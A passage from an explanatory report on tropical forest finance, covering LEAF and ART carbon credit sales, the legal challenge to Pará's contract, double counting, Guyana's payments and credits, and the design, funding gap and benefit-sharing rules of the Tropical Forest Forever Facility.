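ART has issued credits to two of the five sellers. Costa Rica was first, with credits for more than 1 million tonnes from 2017 to 2019, and NICFI's *Costa Rica* describes it as the first country to gain access to LEAF finance. Ghana followed in November 2026 with 6.57 million credits. It expects to sell about 4 million of them for $10 to $13 each, or $43 million in total. The Herald Ghana's *Ghana secures first forest carbon credit issuance, with US$43m in expected payments* quotes the country's lands minister, who warned that "issuance is not payment" because the sales still had to go through.

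Both countries signed in December 2023 for reductions they had already made. Those contracts could not have prevented any clearing in 2017 or 2021, although the hope of an eventual sale may have had some influence. Nepal's agreement is a forward purchase, so it can still affect what the government does, and Pará's also covers later years.

Côte d'Ivoire is selling credits issued under the World Bank's standard. It had already delivered all 10 million tonnes of its contract with the Bank and had a surplus. LEAF still gives priority to TREES credits, but according to UN-REDD's *Introduction Emergent and LEAF Coalition and their safeguards approach*, the coalition can buy the Bank's credits from countries that are moving to TREES. Many countries may need to move, because the Carbon Fund closes in 2028 and the Bank does not plan to maintain its standard as an independent one.

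### The case against Pará's contract

Pará's contract is the largest of the five, with buyers including Amazon, Bayer and H&M. Within months, federal and state prosecutors issued a joint recommendation against it. A national council that oversees prosecutors suspended the recommendation in May 2025, as Nascimento (2025) reported for Pará's own news agency. Public prosecutors in Brazil can sue the government on behalf of indigenous and other traditional communities, and on 3 June the federal prosecutors sued to annul the contract.

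The prosecutors' main complaint is that the state did not properly inform or consult the communities the programme would affect. They also argue that the contract sells credits before they exist, which Brazil's 2024 carbon market law prohibits. Climate Home News' *Pará's Amazon forest carbon deal in doubt as prosecutors move to block* reports that, in their view, Emergent's stated plan to resell the credits adds to the problem, because communities may feel pressure to approve a programme whose credits already have buyers.

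The state replied that it had sold nothing and described the contract as a "pre-agreement" that sets future terms and takes effect only once credits exist, from 2026. That is a reasonable reading, since no money moves before delivery, though the state's communications agency had celebrated a "sale" when the contract was signed. If the contract creates no obligation to purchase, as the state company that signed it maintains, the $180 million is only an estimate of what Pará might earn.

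On 9 June a federal court refused to suspend the contract while the case over its lawfulness continued. It cited clauses requiring free, prior and informed consultation, according to Nascimento's *Federal Court denies request to suspend REDD+ fundraising contract in Pará*. Those clauses do not fully address the prosecutors' objection that the state should have consulted people before it signed.

### Who bears the risk

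Under both kinds of contract, the forest country bears most of the risk of having nothing to deliver. It pays for police, monitoring and support to farmers over several years. If clearing does not fall, or an auditor rejects the figures, the buyer pays it nothing. When Mozambique and the Dominican Republic fell short, the Bank lowered their contract volumes.

The Bank takes on some of this risk when it pays in advance. Its $20.9 million advance to Indonesia was 19% of the contract, and the Bank would have had to recover that money if Indonesia had failed the audit. Sellers to the Bank also face less risk of losing their buyer, because the donors have already paid in the money. Sellers to LEAF depend more on companies still wanting the credits at delivery, except for the share that governments guarantee.

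A low fixed price creates a different risk for the seller. A country that signed at $5 a tonne and later found buyers at $10 would have lost half the value of its tonnes if the Bank's donors had not been willing to release them.

### Counting a tonne once

A country can sell the same tonne twice if two buyers keep separate records. Norway paid Indonesia for 12 million tonnes from 2019–20, and the World Bank paid for 22 million from East Kalimantan in the same period. Indonesia's national result of 237 million tonnes was large enough for both, but the two bought different tonnes only if somebody subtracted the Bank's purchase from the amount available to Norway. Serial numbers prevent double sales within one registry, but somebody has to compare the records of different registries. The Bank's donors have asked it to work on links between its registry and those of ART and Verra.

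Two parties can also claim the same tonne after an honest sale. Suppose a country's climate target allows it to emit 50 million tonnes, and its forest programme brings emissions down to exactly 50 million. It sells 4 million tonnes of the reduction to an airline, which uses them to offset its flights. The country still reports that it has met its target, so both the country and the airline count the same 4 million tonnes.

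A corresponding adjustment corrects this. The selling country adds the 4 million tonnes back to its reported emissions, raising them to 54 million, so it misses its target and has to find another 4 million tonnes of cuts. Governments agreed on the remaining rules for this accounting under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement in Baku in 2024.

The World Bank's contracts mostly avoid the issue by letting the seller keep the claim to the emission reductions. DESNZ reports that 95% of the Carbon Fund pays for reductions that forest countries can count towards their own targets. As with the Amazon Fund's diplomas, the donors get no offset, so their money is a form of aid.

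The case of LEAF's companies is less clear. A company has no target under the Paris Agreement, so if it buys credits without an adjustment, no two governments count the same tonne. But if it tells customers that the credits cancel its own emissions while the forest country counts the same tonnes toward its target, the same reduction is again claimed twice. The company could avoid this by describing the purchase as a contribution to the country's efforts.

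Some buyers need credits with the adjustment. Nepal is the first country to offer them to LEAF's companies, which could use them towards Singapore's carbon tax or under CORSIA, the UN scheme in which airlines offset part of their emissions. Outside LEAF, Gabon agreed in November 2026 to sell CORSIA-eligible TREES credits for about 6 million tonnes to SEFE, an energy company owned by the German government, according to allAfrica's *African Leaders Push To Cash In On Forests As Carbon Trading Gains*. Gabon expects the first deliveries by early 2027 and has not disclosed the price.

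An adjusted credit costs the seller more than an unadjusted one, because the seller gives up the right to count the tonne toward its own target as well as the income from clearing. If Nepal needs the 4 million tonnes for its target, it must replace them with cuts in transport, farming or industry. At $13.75 a tonne, Nepal loses money on the sale if those cuts cost more than what is left after paying to protect the forest.

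## Paying for forest under little threat: Guyana and the Tropical Forest Forever Facility

Most of these contracts pay for reductions in deforestation, so a country that clears almost no forest can earn little from them. For example, a country with 10 million hectares of forest that halves its clearing rate from 1% a year saves 50,000 hectares a year. At the Amazon Fund's original rates, which come to $1,835 a hectare, it would earn $92 million a year. A country with the same area of forest that clears 0.05% a year would earn $9 million a year if it stopped clearing altogether, and nothing if it kept clearing at the same rate.

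The second government could earn more by letting clearing rise for a few years to raise its reference level, then reducing clearing again. Or it might turn to mining and ranching for income, since buyers have no interest in its forest. A payer can avoid both problems by paying for every standing hectare, but then most of the money goes to forest that nobody was about to clear. Norway and the certifier ART have each tried a different compromise in Guyana, and Brazil is now raising money for a third.

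### Norway's formula for Guyana

Forest covers more than four fifths of Guyana, a small country on the northern coast of South America. In the 2000s it lost about 0.03% of that forest a year. Norway promised it up to $250 million in November 2009, to be paid by 2015. Measured against its own average, Guyana could have earned almost none of this. The two governments' joint concept note, as they revised it in 2011, therefore took the midpoint between Guyana's rate and an average of 0.52% for developing countries:

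reference level = (0.03% + 0.52%) ÷ 2 = 0.275%

In the first year, to September 2010, Guyana lost about 10,300 of its 18.4 million hectares, or 0.056%. The price was $5 a tonne and each hectare counted as 367 tonnes of carbon dioxide, as in Brazil:

- reference level = 18.4 million × 0.275% = 50,600 hectares
- reduction = 50,600 − 10,300 = 40,300 hectares
- carbon dioxide = 40,300 × 367 = 14.8 million tonnes
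- value = 14.8 million × $5 = $74 million

That is the value before deductions for logging and other damage. Guyana had cleared nearly twice its own average of 0.03%, so it would have earned nothing under a purely historical reference level. Five such years would have been worth $370 million, well above Norway's limit.

The midpoint is less arbitrary than it looks, because reference levels set this way for every country add up to the total being cleared. Suppose one country clears 0.03% of its forest a year and another with the same area of forest clears 1.01%, so that the average is 0.52%. Under Guyana's rule, their reference levels are 0.275% and 0.765%. These add up to 1.04%, the same as the two countries' actual rates. A payer who netted one country's result against the other's would therefore pay only for a fall in the total. But Norway used the rule only for Guyana. It based Brazil's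 level on Brazil's own past deforestation, so no other country's level was lowered to offset the increase in Guyana's.

The concept note also reduced the payment once Guyana's annual deforestation rate passed 0.056%, and cut it to zero at 0.1%. Those rates are about 8,100 hectares apart, so each extra hectare cleared in that range would have cost Guyana $9,100 on average, five times what the plain formula would have deducted. Norway was paying mostly for forest that was in little danger, but nearly all of the money depended on what happened to the few thousand hectares at risk. Deforestation still rose to 0.079% in 2012, mainly because of gold mining, and this reduced Guyana's payment for that year. Researchers have since estimated that the country nonetheless lost less tree cover than it would have without the payments.

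### Guyana's carbon credits

Guyana next turned to companies. ART TREES, the standard that LEAF uses, lets countries with high forest cover and low deforestation choose a special crediting level:

crediting level = average past emissions + up to 0.05% of the carbon in the forest

The size of the addition depends on a score that rises with forest cover and falls with clearing. For a country whose forest holds 20 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and whose forest emissions stay at their past average of 10 million tonnes a year, the largest possible addition is another 10 million tonnes. The country can then receive up to 10 million credits a year, before deductions, although its emissions haven't changed. At that maximum, it is in effect credited as if its emissions would otherwise have doubled.

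In December 2022 ART issued Guyana 33.47 million credits for the years 2016 to 2020. That month Hess, an American oil company with a 30% share in Guyana's main offshore oil block, agreed to buy 37.5 million credits for at least $750 million, three times Norway's whole pledge. The contract covers 12.5 million credits from each of three periods:

| Years | Minimum price | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | $15 | $187.5 million |
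| 2021–2025 | $20 | $250 million |
| 2026–2030 | $25 | $312.5 million |

Whether these credits are emission reductions depends on what would have happened to the forest without the payments. Their defenders point out that past clearing is a poor guide in a country where a new road or a higher gold price can make remote forest profitable to clear. If a country can't sell credits until its forest is under threat, miners may start clearing it before any payments begin. The Environmental Defense Fund argues that including countries like Guyana also reduces leakage. And it seems unfair to pay Brazil for clearing less than it used to while paying nothing to a country that never cleared much.

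These are good reasons to send Guyana money, but they do not show that the money kept a particular number of tonnes out of the air. The 0.05% rule applies to every qualifying country, whether or not anybody is building a road there. The first third of the sale to Hess, like the first LEAF contracts, pays for years that were already over.

Calling the payment a purchase of carbon credits matters most when the buyer burns or sells fossil fuels. If Hess had given Guyana $750 million to look after its forest, without receiving credits, nobody would need to know how many tonnes of carbon the money saved. But when a company uses credits to cancel its own emissions, each credit for carbon that would have stayed in the trees anyway lets the company stop counting a tonne that it emitted and did not offset. At $15 a credit, if only one credit in five represents carbon that would otherwise have been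 released, the buyer pays $75 for each tonne it avoids. That price might still be worth paying, but the company can then claim only a fifth of the tonnes.

ART has since issued Guyana credits for 2021 that carry a corresponding adjustment, which airlines can use under CORSIA. If Guyana had a tight national limit, it would have to cut a tonne elsewhere for each of these credits, so the climate would gain even from a credit that represented no real reduction. But a country whose forest absorbs more carbon than its economy emits can add many tonnes back to its national emissions count before any limit forces it to make cuts elsewhere.

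### Brazil's alternative

The Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF) would pay for hectares of forest instead of tonnes of carbon and issue no credits. According to *TFFF*, a critical account by Global Forest Coalition, Kenneth Lay, a senior World Bank executive, had the idea more than 15 years ago, and the Center for Global Development, an American research group, circulated a version in 2018. Brazil presented its own version at the Dubai climate conference in 2023. Six forest countries and six possible sponsors, including Norway and Germany, then helped work out the details (Government of Brazil, 2025).

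The Facility has two arms. One is an investment fund that borrows money and buys bonds, and the other distributes the profits to forest countries, according to the World Bank's *Tropical Forest Forever Facility*. Hoel-Holt and Valseth (2025), in *New financing mechanism for rainforest conservation*, set out the sums as Brazil planned them early that year. (They work for Vista Analyse, a Norwegian consultancy, and Rainforest Foundation Norway, which wants Norway to invest, commissioned the report.)

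- Governments and foundations lend $25 billion, and private investors lend $100 billion.
- The fund puts the $125 billion into bonds, mainly from developing countries, that yield 7.6%, or $9.5 billion a year.
- It pays its lenders 4.9%, or $6.1 billion.
- The remaining 2.7%, or $3.4 billion, goes to forest countries.

As many as 74 countries could take part, with more than a billion hectares of moist tropical forest between them. The plan is to pay them about $4 a hectare each year. At that rate, a billion hectares would cost about $4 billion a year, so $3.4 billion is enough only if some countries don't qualify or lose part of their payment for clearing forest.

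The sponsors' money also protects the private lenders. If investments do badly, the sponsors lose money first, so the fund should be able to borrow $4 privately, at a low interest rate, for every $1 it gets from a government. In Woodwell Climate's *Bringing finance to forests*, forest policy specialist Frances Seymour calls this use of public capital the innovative feature of the design.

Sponsors lend to the Facility once and expect to be repaid, so forest countries would depend on the bond market rather than on each year's aid budget.

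### What a country would receive

The Facility deducts $400 for each hectare a country clears, up to 0.3% of its forest, and $800 for each hectare between 0.3% and 0.5%. A country with 10 million hectares that clears 0.2% a year loses 20,000 hectares:

- payment for standing forest = 10 million × $4 = $40 million
- deduction = 20,000 × $400 = $8 million
- amount received = $32 million

For the same country, other rates of clearing give:

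| Forest cleared per year | Deduction | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | $40 million |
| 0.1% | $4 million | $36 million |
| 0.2% | $8 million | $32 million |
| 0.3% | $12 million | $28 million |
| 0.4% | $20 million | $20 million |
| 0.5% | $28 million | $12 million |
| Above 0.5% | – | 0 |

To join, a government must show that forest clearing is below 0.5% and falling, and afterwards it must keep the rate from rising. The rate is averaged over three years, so one bad year does not necessarily disqualify a country. The rules allow an extra 0.1% after a hurricane, earthquake or similar disaster.

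The 0.5% limit excludes countries that are losing forest fast. World Resources Institute, an American research organisation that supports the Facility, gives Bolivia as an example and hopes that the prospect of payment will persuade such countries to meet the limit. A country just above the limit has a good reason to try, but one that clears 1% of its forest a year would have to halve its clearing before it received any money, so REDD+ suits it better.

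The Facility would pay Guyana about $70 million if it cleared 0.056% of its 18.4 million hectares of forest, close to the $74 million under Norway's formula in the 2009 agreement. Brazil has over 300 million hectares of rainforest, and clearing in its Amazon averaged about 5,200 square kilometres a year in 2024–2026, according to INPE. At that rate, the Facility would pay Brazil roughly $1 billion a year. By comparison, all donors together gave the Amazon Fund $1.58 billion between 2009 and 2025.

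Hoel-Holt and Valseth describe the reference level for these sums as the forest that stood the year before, so no one has to forecast what each country would otherwise have cleared. A government can't raise its payment by predicting catastrophic forest loss or by having cleared heavily in the past.

The Facility's spending rules still require a forecast, though a smaller one. According to Inesc (2025), a Brazilian research and advocacy group, governments must show that the payments will not replace money already in their conservation budgets before they can be eligible. This is easy to check in the first year, but after ten years nobody can know what the environment ministry's budget would have been without the Facility.

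A country also loses less money by clearing forest just before it joins than just after. In the year before joining, clearing a hectare loses it only the future payments on that hectare, without the deduction that applies a year after joining. Hoel-Holt and Valseth consider this a limited danger, because clearing must be falling when a country joins and governments don't fully control it. The requirement that clearing be falling seems the stronger protection.

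### The price of one more hectare

A payment of $4 a hectare looks far too small to compete with a cattle ranch. It works out at about one cent per tonne of carbon dioxide stored for a year. But a government deciding whether to allow more clearing also has to consider the deduction. Hoel-Holt and Valseth add the two together, assuming that the payment grows by 2% a year and that the government discounts future money at 10%:

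- future payments lost = $4 ÷ (10% − 2%) = $50
- deduction = $400 or $800
- total cost of clearing one hectare = $450 or $850

At 367 tonnes a hectare, that payment equals a carbon price of $1.20 to $2.30 a tonne, less than half of what Norway pays Brazil and Indonesia. It would not stop a government that wanted more soy or oil palm. Soy in Brazil was worth $4,160 a hectare over 30 years in one of the studies that Hoel-Holt and Valseth review.

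They think the Facility can outbid the less profitable kinds of farming, especially cattle, but their evidence is mixed. The 2008 study that gave the soy figure valued dairy farming in Brazil at $218 a hectare and medium-sized cattle ranches at $525. A 2024 study found that farms in Brazil earned between $130 and $935 a hectare each year, with cattle at the bottom of the range. If a government values $130 a year the same way as the lost payments above, it comes to about $1,600, nearly twice the largest deduction. So by the 2024 figures, even a fairly poor ranch may be worth more than the Facility deducts.

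Their argument about enforcement is stronger, since the state gets little from illegal clearing. Between 2011 and 2020, the chance that Brazil would penalise illegal clearing in a given year was 13%, and offenders pay about 5% of the fines. Monitoring and policing cost Brazil about $3.20 per hectare of standing forest between 2004 and 2015, so $4 a hectare could cover the full cost. The money would be very useful to a government that wants to stop land-grabbers but cannot afford enough police. A government that doesn't want to stop them would do so only if the deduction persuaded it to.

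Most of the payment is still for forest that would have stood anyway. Suppose the country with 10 million hectares would clear 0.2% a year without the Facility and 0.1% with it. The Facility pays $36 million a year and saves 10,000 hectares, so each hectare saved costs $3,600, or about $10 a tonne. If the country would have cleared only 0.1% without the Facility, the $36 million saves no forest.

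Hoel-Holt and Valseth accept that this is a weakness, but they point out that the deduction can't exist without the payment. A foreign fund can't fine a sovereign state; it can only offer payments and then reduce them. Norway's agreement with Guyana worked the same way, with a much steeper penalty over a much narrower range.

### Who bears the investment risk

The fund can pay forest countries because bonds from developing countries yield 2.7 percentage points more than it pays its own lenders. Investors demand that extra yield largely because some of those borrowers will default. The gap brings in $3.4 billion a year before any losses from defaults. If defaults cost the fund an average of 1% of its portfolio each year, about $2.1 billion would be left.

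Forest countries take the first losses. If the fund's income fell by a tenth, from $9.5 billion to $8.55 billion, it would still owe its lenders $6.1 billion. The money for forests would drop from $3.4 billion to $2.4 billion, a fall of 28%, and would reach zero if income fell by a little over a third. The sponsors would start to lose money only after that, followed by the private lenders.

This order makes the fund attractive to lenders, but it means that a financial crisis in the developing world would cut forest countries' payments just as their own tax revenue was falling. The deduction for cleared forest would shrink too, making clearing cheaper. According to a Mongabay report excerpted by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a country loses the equivalent of 100 hectares' payment for each cleared hectare if the payment rate falls below $4 a hectare. At $2 a hectare, the deduction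 would be $200.

Some of the money also returns to the countries it came from, because the surplus comes from interest that developing countries pay on their bonds. Brazil's treasury could pay the fund 7.6% on a bond and get part of it back as a reward for keeping its forest. Brazil still gains, because it would otherwise have paid the interest to another investor. But this arrangement means that rich countries give up much less than $3.4 billion a year.

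Sponsors mainly give up the higher interest they could earn elsewhere at the same risk. Hoel-Holt and Valseth put the fair return for a sponsor at 5.8% to 6.8%, compared with the planned 4.9%. They recommend that Norway treat 20% to 25% of its loan as spending, which would be $600 million to $750 million of a $3 billion loan. On the Facility's own, more optimistic view of the risk, the share would be 9%. Germany has gone further and promised its $1.15 billion without interest, according to *The Tropical Forest Forever Facility and Its Role in International Forest Finance* (2026) from SWP, a German policy institute. If the fund earns 7.6% on that money and pays no interest, it has $87 million a year for forests, instead of the $31 million it would have after paying 4.9%.

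The day after the launch, 160 civil society and indigenous groups rejected the Facility as colonialist and said that it put profits first and ignored the causes of deforestation, according to Global Forest Coalition's *Tropical Forest Fund Fails its First Test as Belém Climate Conference Begins* (2025). The Facility indeed does nothing directly about demand for beef and soy. It is less clear whether it puts profits first, because private lenders get only a low, safe rate of interest, though they are paid before the forest countries. The rules reserve at least a fifth of each country's payment for indigenous peoples and local communities.

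### Damaged forest and other ecosystems

A forest can lose much of its carbon without disappearing, and the Facility would detect only some of this damage. It counts burned forest, identified by fire scars in satellite images. The third version of Brazil's plan raised the deduction for each burned hectare from the original $100 to $140, which equals the payment for 35 hectares. Plant-for-the-Planet, a German foundation, welcomed the increase.

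Even at $140 a hectare, the burnt forest that Diniz and colleagues mapped in July 2013 alone would cost Brazil about $100 million. Fires can spread in a dry year without any government intending it, so countries have some reason to resist a higher charge.

World Resources Institute wants the rules to cover logging, roads, mines and the damage along forest edges as well. It says that satellite images with pixels of 10 or 30 metres can detect these. It also objects to the proposal to ignore patches smaller than one hectare. (The institute runs Global Forest Watch, which the Facility may use in countries without a system of their own, so it has an interest in how the monitoring works.)

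The omission matters because the Facility counts land as forest if trees at least 5 metres tall cover a minimum of 20% to 30% of the ground. Loggers could thin a forest from 90% cover to 35%, and the government would still receive the full $4 a hectare. Light logging is hard to measure fairly, as INPE's analysts have found, but roads and mines are much easier to see, so the case for counting them is better than the case for counting every felled tree. In Guyana, gold miners do most of the clearing, and a one-hectare minimum could hide a good deal of it.

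The Facility pays only for moist forest, so clearing could also move to land it does not cover. A government could protect the Amazon and let farmers clear the Cerrado. According to the development news site Devex, under the third version of the plan a country must report a significant rise in the conversion of other ecosystems and could lose its payments. World Resources Institute likes the idea but expects difficulties, because satellites are worse at measuring clearing in dry, sparse woodland. A threat to withhold all payments is also hard to carry out if the evidence is disputed.

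SWP adds that the Facility can pay for the same forest as REDD+. Guyana could therefore collect $4 a hectare and keep selling credits. This need not be double counting, because the Facility doesn't claim any tonnes of carbon. But if the Facility reduces clearing, a country whose reference level was set before it joined could sell that reduction as credits, and the buyer would be paying for one that had already happened.

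### The race to $10 billion

Brazil launched the Facility in Belém on 6 November 2025 with pledges of $5.5 billion. A year later, Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, reported from the Antalya climate conference that government pledges had reached $7.8 billion. Germany had made its pledge soon after the launch. Britain added a loan of £400 million in September 2026, according to the World Resources Institute's *STATEMENT* (2026), and the Netherlands pledged $500 million in October. A forest summit in Antalya on 11 November produced no new government pledges. A group of foundations promised $88 million, which left the fund $2.1 billion short of $10 billion.

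That figure matters because Norway's loan of up to $3 billion, the largest, is conditional. *Q&A Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF)*, from Norway's Ministry of Climate and Environment, lists four conditions: sponsor countries must raise at least $10 billion by the end of 2026, Norway must not provide more than 20% of the total, the risk to its loan must be acceptable, and parliament must approve. If sponsors do not raise the $10 billion, the fund could lose more than a third of the money pledged so far.

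The 20% limit on Norway's share may be as much of a problem as the deadline. If it applies only to the sponsors' money, Norway can lend at most $2 billion of a $10 billion total, and it could lend the full $3 billion only if the total reached $15 billion.

Exame blames the slow progress on American tariffs, on a war in Iran that raised energy prices and military spending, and on the chance that President Lula would lose October's election. The Dutch announced their pledge the day after he won. Although Brazil chairs the Facility jointly with Norway, sponsors evidently doubted that it would survive a change of government in Brasília, which is discouraging for a fund meant to be permanent.

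On 15 November Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, narrowed the gap by promising up to 560 million Canadian dollars ($392.5 million) over four years (Dey, *Canada pledges up to $392.5 million for Brazil-led tropical forest fund*, Reuters). That brought the total to about $8.3 billion, leaving a gap of $1.7 billion, according to Exame's *Canadá promete até US$ 400 milhões ao TFFF* (2026). Canada had not said whether the money would be a loan, a guarantee or capital. Brazil's finance ministry gives the same total in Tarde's *Fundo global de florestas amplia investimentos na Mata Atlântica*. This total includes money from foundations, but Norway's condition mentions only sponsor countries, so the gap under that condition could be slightly wider.

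Even if the pledges arrive in time, forest countries will have to wait to be paid. The interim board adopted a charter in July 2026, but TFFF (2026) lists an operations manual and the investment fund itself among the things still to come. Exame reported that the fund also had to register in Luxembourg and open a bank account, which it expected to do in December. After that it must borrow from private investors, buy bonds and earn interest on them. The first payments therefore look unlikely before the second half of 2027, and 2028 seems more realistic.

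The payments would also be much smaller than $4 a hectare. With $10 billion from sponsors and four times as much from private lenders, the fund would have $50 billion. At 2.7%, it would earn $1.35 billion a year for forests, or $1.35 a hectare if a billion hectares qualified. The deduction for clearing a hectare would fall to $135, and Guyana would receive about $23 million. Several sponsors also plan to pay in stages, Norway until 2035 and Germany over ten years, so the first payments could be even lower. The World Resources Institute thinks even a smaller fund would make a significant difference. It might help the budget of a poor forest country, but a deduction of $135 a hectare, or 37 cents a tonne, would hardly change how much forest a government lets ranchers clear.

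## Who receives the money inside the country

A finance ministry or a national fund receives REDD+ payments, but ranchers, miners, state governors, mayors and villages make most of the decisions that determine how much forest is cleared. The payments can influence them only if some of the money reaches them, or if the government spends it on changing what they do.

A government can give grants to projects, divide the money among its states by formula, pay communities or landholders directly, or put it in the general budget. The choice depends partly on who deserves the money. *Results-Based Forest Conservation Funding* (Correa, van der Hoff and Rajão, 2019) lists six possible grounds for a claim: legal rights to the forest, reducing emissions, never having emitted much, bearing the costs, helping to run the programme, and poverty. For example, a rancher who stops clearing forest can claim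 for reducing emissions, while a village that never cleared any can claim for never having emitted much.

### Grants and budgets

By 2017 donors had given the Amazon Fund more than $1.2 billion. Correa and colleagues found that BNDES had committed $667 million of this to 96 projects and had paid out $405 million, about a third of the donations. The commitments included $257 million for state governments, $241 million for NGOs and $141 million for federal agencies. Only six of the region's 772 municipalities received grants directly, worth $7.8 million in total. Half of the NGOs, usually large professional organisations, received 80% of the money paid to NGOs.

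One would expect that pattern when applicants need skilled staff to write a proposal. Grants did concentrate in the belt where people had cleared most forest since 2000, but they tended to arrive after clearing had fallen. Of the ten municipalities with the most clearing in 2017, only two were among the top 100 for funding per hectare.

A donor can trace a grant to a helicopter or a fire brigade, but it can't easily tell whether the government would have bought the helicopter anyway. Norway's first contract required the Amazon Fund to add to Brazil's own spending. Yet Ibama, the environmental police, received more in grants from the fund while its budget for inspections and for fighting fires and deforestation fell from $51 million in 2014 to $29 million in 2017. INPE's budget roughly halved between 2010 and 2017. Brazil was in a fiscal crisis, so the budgets might have fallen without the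 grants, and Correa and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the grants caused the cuts. To the extent that the grants replaced tax money, the fund was supporting Brazil's general budget.

The Tropical Forest Forever Facility would send most of its money "directly to national budgets", according to the United Nations. A finance ministry can change farm credit, land registration and policing across a whole country, which no NGO can do. But once the money is mixed with tax revenue, nobody can trace what it was spent on.

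### Brazil's formula for the Amazon states

Brazil also divides its certified results between the federal government and the nine Amazon states. Each share is a fundraising limit, meaning the number of tonnes for which that government may seek payment. CONAREDD+'s 2017 resolution gives 40% to the federal government and 60% to the states:

state's share = 30% × (its forest ÷ all forest) + 30% × (its reduction ÷ total reduction)

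A state's reduction is its average clearing in a reference period minus its clearing in the year concerned, so it can be negative. Any state whose total is below 2% gets 2%, and the other states give up part of their shares to cover the difference.

CONAREDD+ (2022) applied the formula to 2019, measuring each state against its average for 1996–2015. The table gives five of the nine states:

| State | Average clearing (km²) | Clearing in 2019 (km²) | Share for forest | Share for reduction | Final share |
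|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mato Grosso | 4,723 | 1,702 | 2.86% | 24.10% | 23.48% |
| Amazonas | 726 | 1,434 | 13.60% | −5.65% | 6.93% |
| Rondônia | 1,888 | 1,257 | 1.12% | 5.03% | 5.36% |
| Amapá | 37 | 32 | 1.04% | 0.04% | 2.00% |
| Roraima | 235 | 590 | 1.43% | −2.83% | 2.00% |

Mato Grosso has about a fifth as much forest as Amazonas but received more than three times the share, because it used to clear so much. Amazonas nearly doubled its clearing and still received a larger share than Rondônia, which had cut clearing by a third. The 2% minimum gave Amapá, which clears almost nothing, the same share as Roraima, where clearing had more than doubled. Bringing Amapá, Roraima and two other states up to the minimum took 7.71% of the national total from the remaining five.

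The formula gives a governor only a weak reason to reduce clearing. If a state avoids another tonne of emissions and the national total also rises by one tonne, the state's limit rises by 0.3 tonnes through the reduction criterion. Mato Grosso gets about 0.03 tonnes more through the forest criterion, and the federal government and the other states get the rest. At $5 a tonne, Mato Grosso could therefore seek at most about $1.65 for each additional tonne it avoids.

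A state receiving the minimum share has even less to gain, because it gets only 2% of the payment for each extra tonne, or 10 cents. Clearing in Acre had risen from an average of 433 square kilometres to 682, and the state would have had to cut that year's figure by about half before its share rose above 2%.

Under the resolution, these limits do not guarantee revenue, and a state still has to find a payer. CONAREDD+ had 173.5 million tonnes to divide for 2019, but the environment ministry later found no basis for donations to the Amazon Fund for that year.

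### Payments to villages in Guyana

Guyana pays its indigenous villages directly. Its development strategy promises them at least 15% of the revenue from carbon credits. Guyana's Department of Public Information reports in *Guyana positions indigenous leadership at centre of climate policy* that they received 15% to 26% a year over the past three years, a total of 14.4 billion Guyanese dollars (about $69 million). That is about 20% of the $353 million that VietNamNet's *Kiếm hàng trăm triệu USD từ rừng* reports Guyana had earned from credits by June 2026. Each of the 252 villages gets roughly $48,000 to $167,000 a year, depending on its population.

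Villages spend the money on projects such as school kitchens, nurseries and community businesses. Vice President Bharrat Jagdeo counts more than 3,000 projects in four years (Cato, 2026, *Jagdeo Urges World Leaders To Back Forest Protection With Financing*). All these figures come from the government or from reports that repeat its claims, and it is hard to judge from the number of projects how useful they were.

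The other 80% or so goes to national priorities and projects that serve several communities. Whether a fifth is a fair share for the villages depends on how much of the forest is theirs. Indigenous peoples hold title to 16.4% of Guyana's land, so by that measure a fifth is slightly more than their share. But in a survey of 85 titled villages, 90% said their titles did not cover all their traditional land, and other communities have no title at all.

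The payments give a village little reason to prevent clearing on its own land, because the amount depends on its population and the country's total credit sales rather than on how much of its own forest it keeps. Suppose mining near one village releases a tonne of carbon dioxide and leaves Guyana with one fewer credit to sell at $20. The villages together lose $4, and an average village loses less than 2 cents.

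### The complaint about consent

The survey comes from the Amerindian Peoples Association, an indigenous advocacy group that complained to ART, the certifier, in March 2023. Guyana had applied in December 2020 for credits covering all its forest, including titled village land. The government held village meetings only between November 2021 and June 2022, and these covered its whole development strategy. *ART's Controversial Certification of Carbon Credits to the Government of Guyana* (Amerindian Peoples Association, Forest Peoples Programme and Rainforest Foundation US, 2024) argues that villages never gave free, prior and informed consent, which means agreeing in advance, without pressure and with enough information to decide.

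The government relied on an endorsement from the National Toshaos Council, which brings together the elected village leaders. The three groups reply that under Guyanese law only a village can decide about its titled land. They also point out that a village can refuse its share of the money but can't leave the scheme, so the government still counts its forest and sells the credits.

ART rejected the complaint on 18 May 2023. Its review found that ART had followed its own procedures and had extended the public comment period from one month to nine. ART treated many of the association's concerns as disputes with the government, which it doesn't judge. It also said nobody had questioned the council's authority until the 2016–2020 audit was complete, so the next audit would consider that point, according to Stabroek News' *Complaint by APA over carbon credits rejected* (2023). ART promised clearer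 reports and better guidance on complaints. The government welcomed the decision and said no indigenous community had supported the complaint, according to Guyana Chronicle's *APA's call for suspension of Guyana's carbon credits rejected*.

The review was not very independent because its author was the general counsel of Winrock International, the nonprofit that hosts ART's secretariat, though she had no part in ART's operations. The association appealed in June, but the appeal ended in October without a ruling on whether villages had consented. Kaieteur News (2023) reported that the association said it was being forced to withdraw, while the three groups later said the secretariat had dismissed the appeal.

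Much of the dispute comes from what ART asks an auditor to check. The Amerindian Peoples Association (2024) objects that governments largely report on their own compliance with the safeguards, and that governments have five years before they must meet the indicators that measure outcomes. The auditor in Guyana visited some villages and interviewed critics, but the three groups say the auditor's job under the rules was only to evaluate the government's report.

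The council's support is some evidence that many villages wanted the money, but it doesn't answer the objection about opting out. A national programme has a good reason to measure every forest, because leakage is easier to miss when some are left out, but that is not a reason to sell every credit. Guyana could measure the whole country and then subtract the credits generated by villages that refused, much as ART already requires sellers to subtract carbon they have no right to sell.

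### The 20% rule

The Tropical Forest Forever Facility requires governments to pass at least 20% of their payments to indigenous peoples and local communities. Human Rights Watch's *Hope for World's Forests and Their Defenders at COP31* (2026) says the rule was a response to demands from territorial leaders and civil society groups, itself included. Each country has to choose one of two routes, which Meia Hora's *Cartilha lançada na COP31 orientará indígenas sobre fundo florestal* (2026) describes:

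- The government receives the whole payment and transfers the 20% to an account set up by a national committee of indigenous and community representatives.
- The Facility sends the 20% to an international agency, which pays it into the communities' own accounts.

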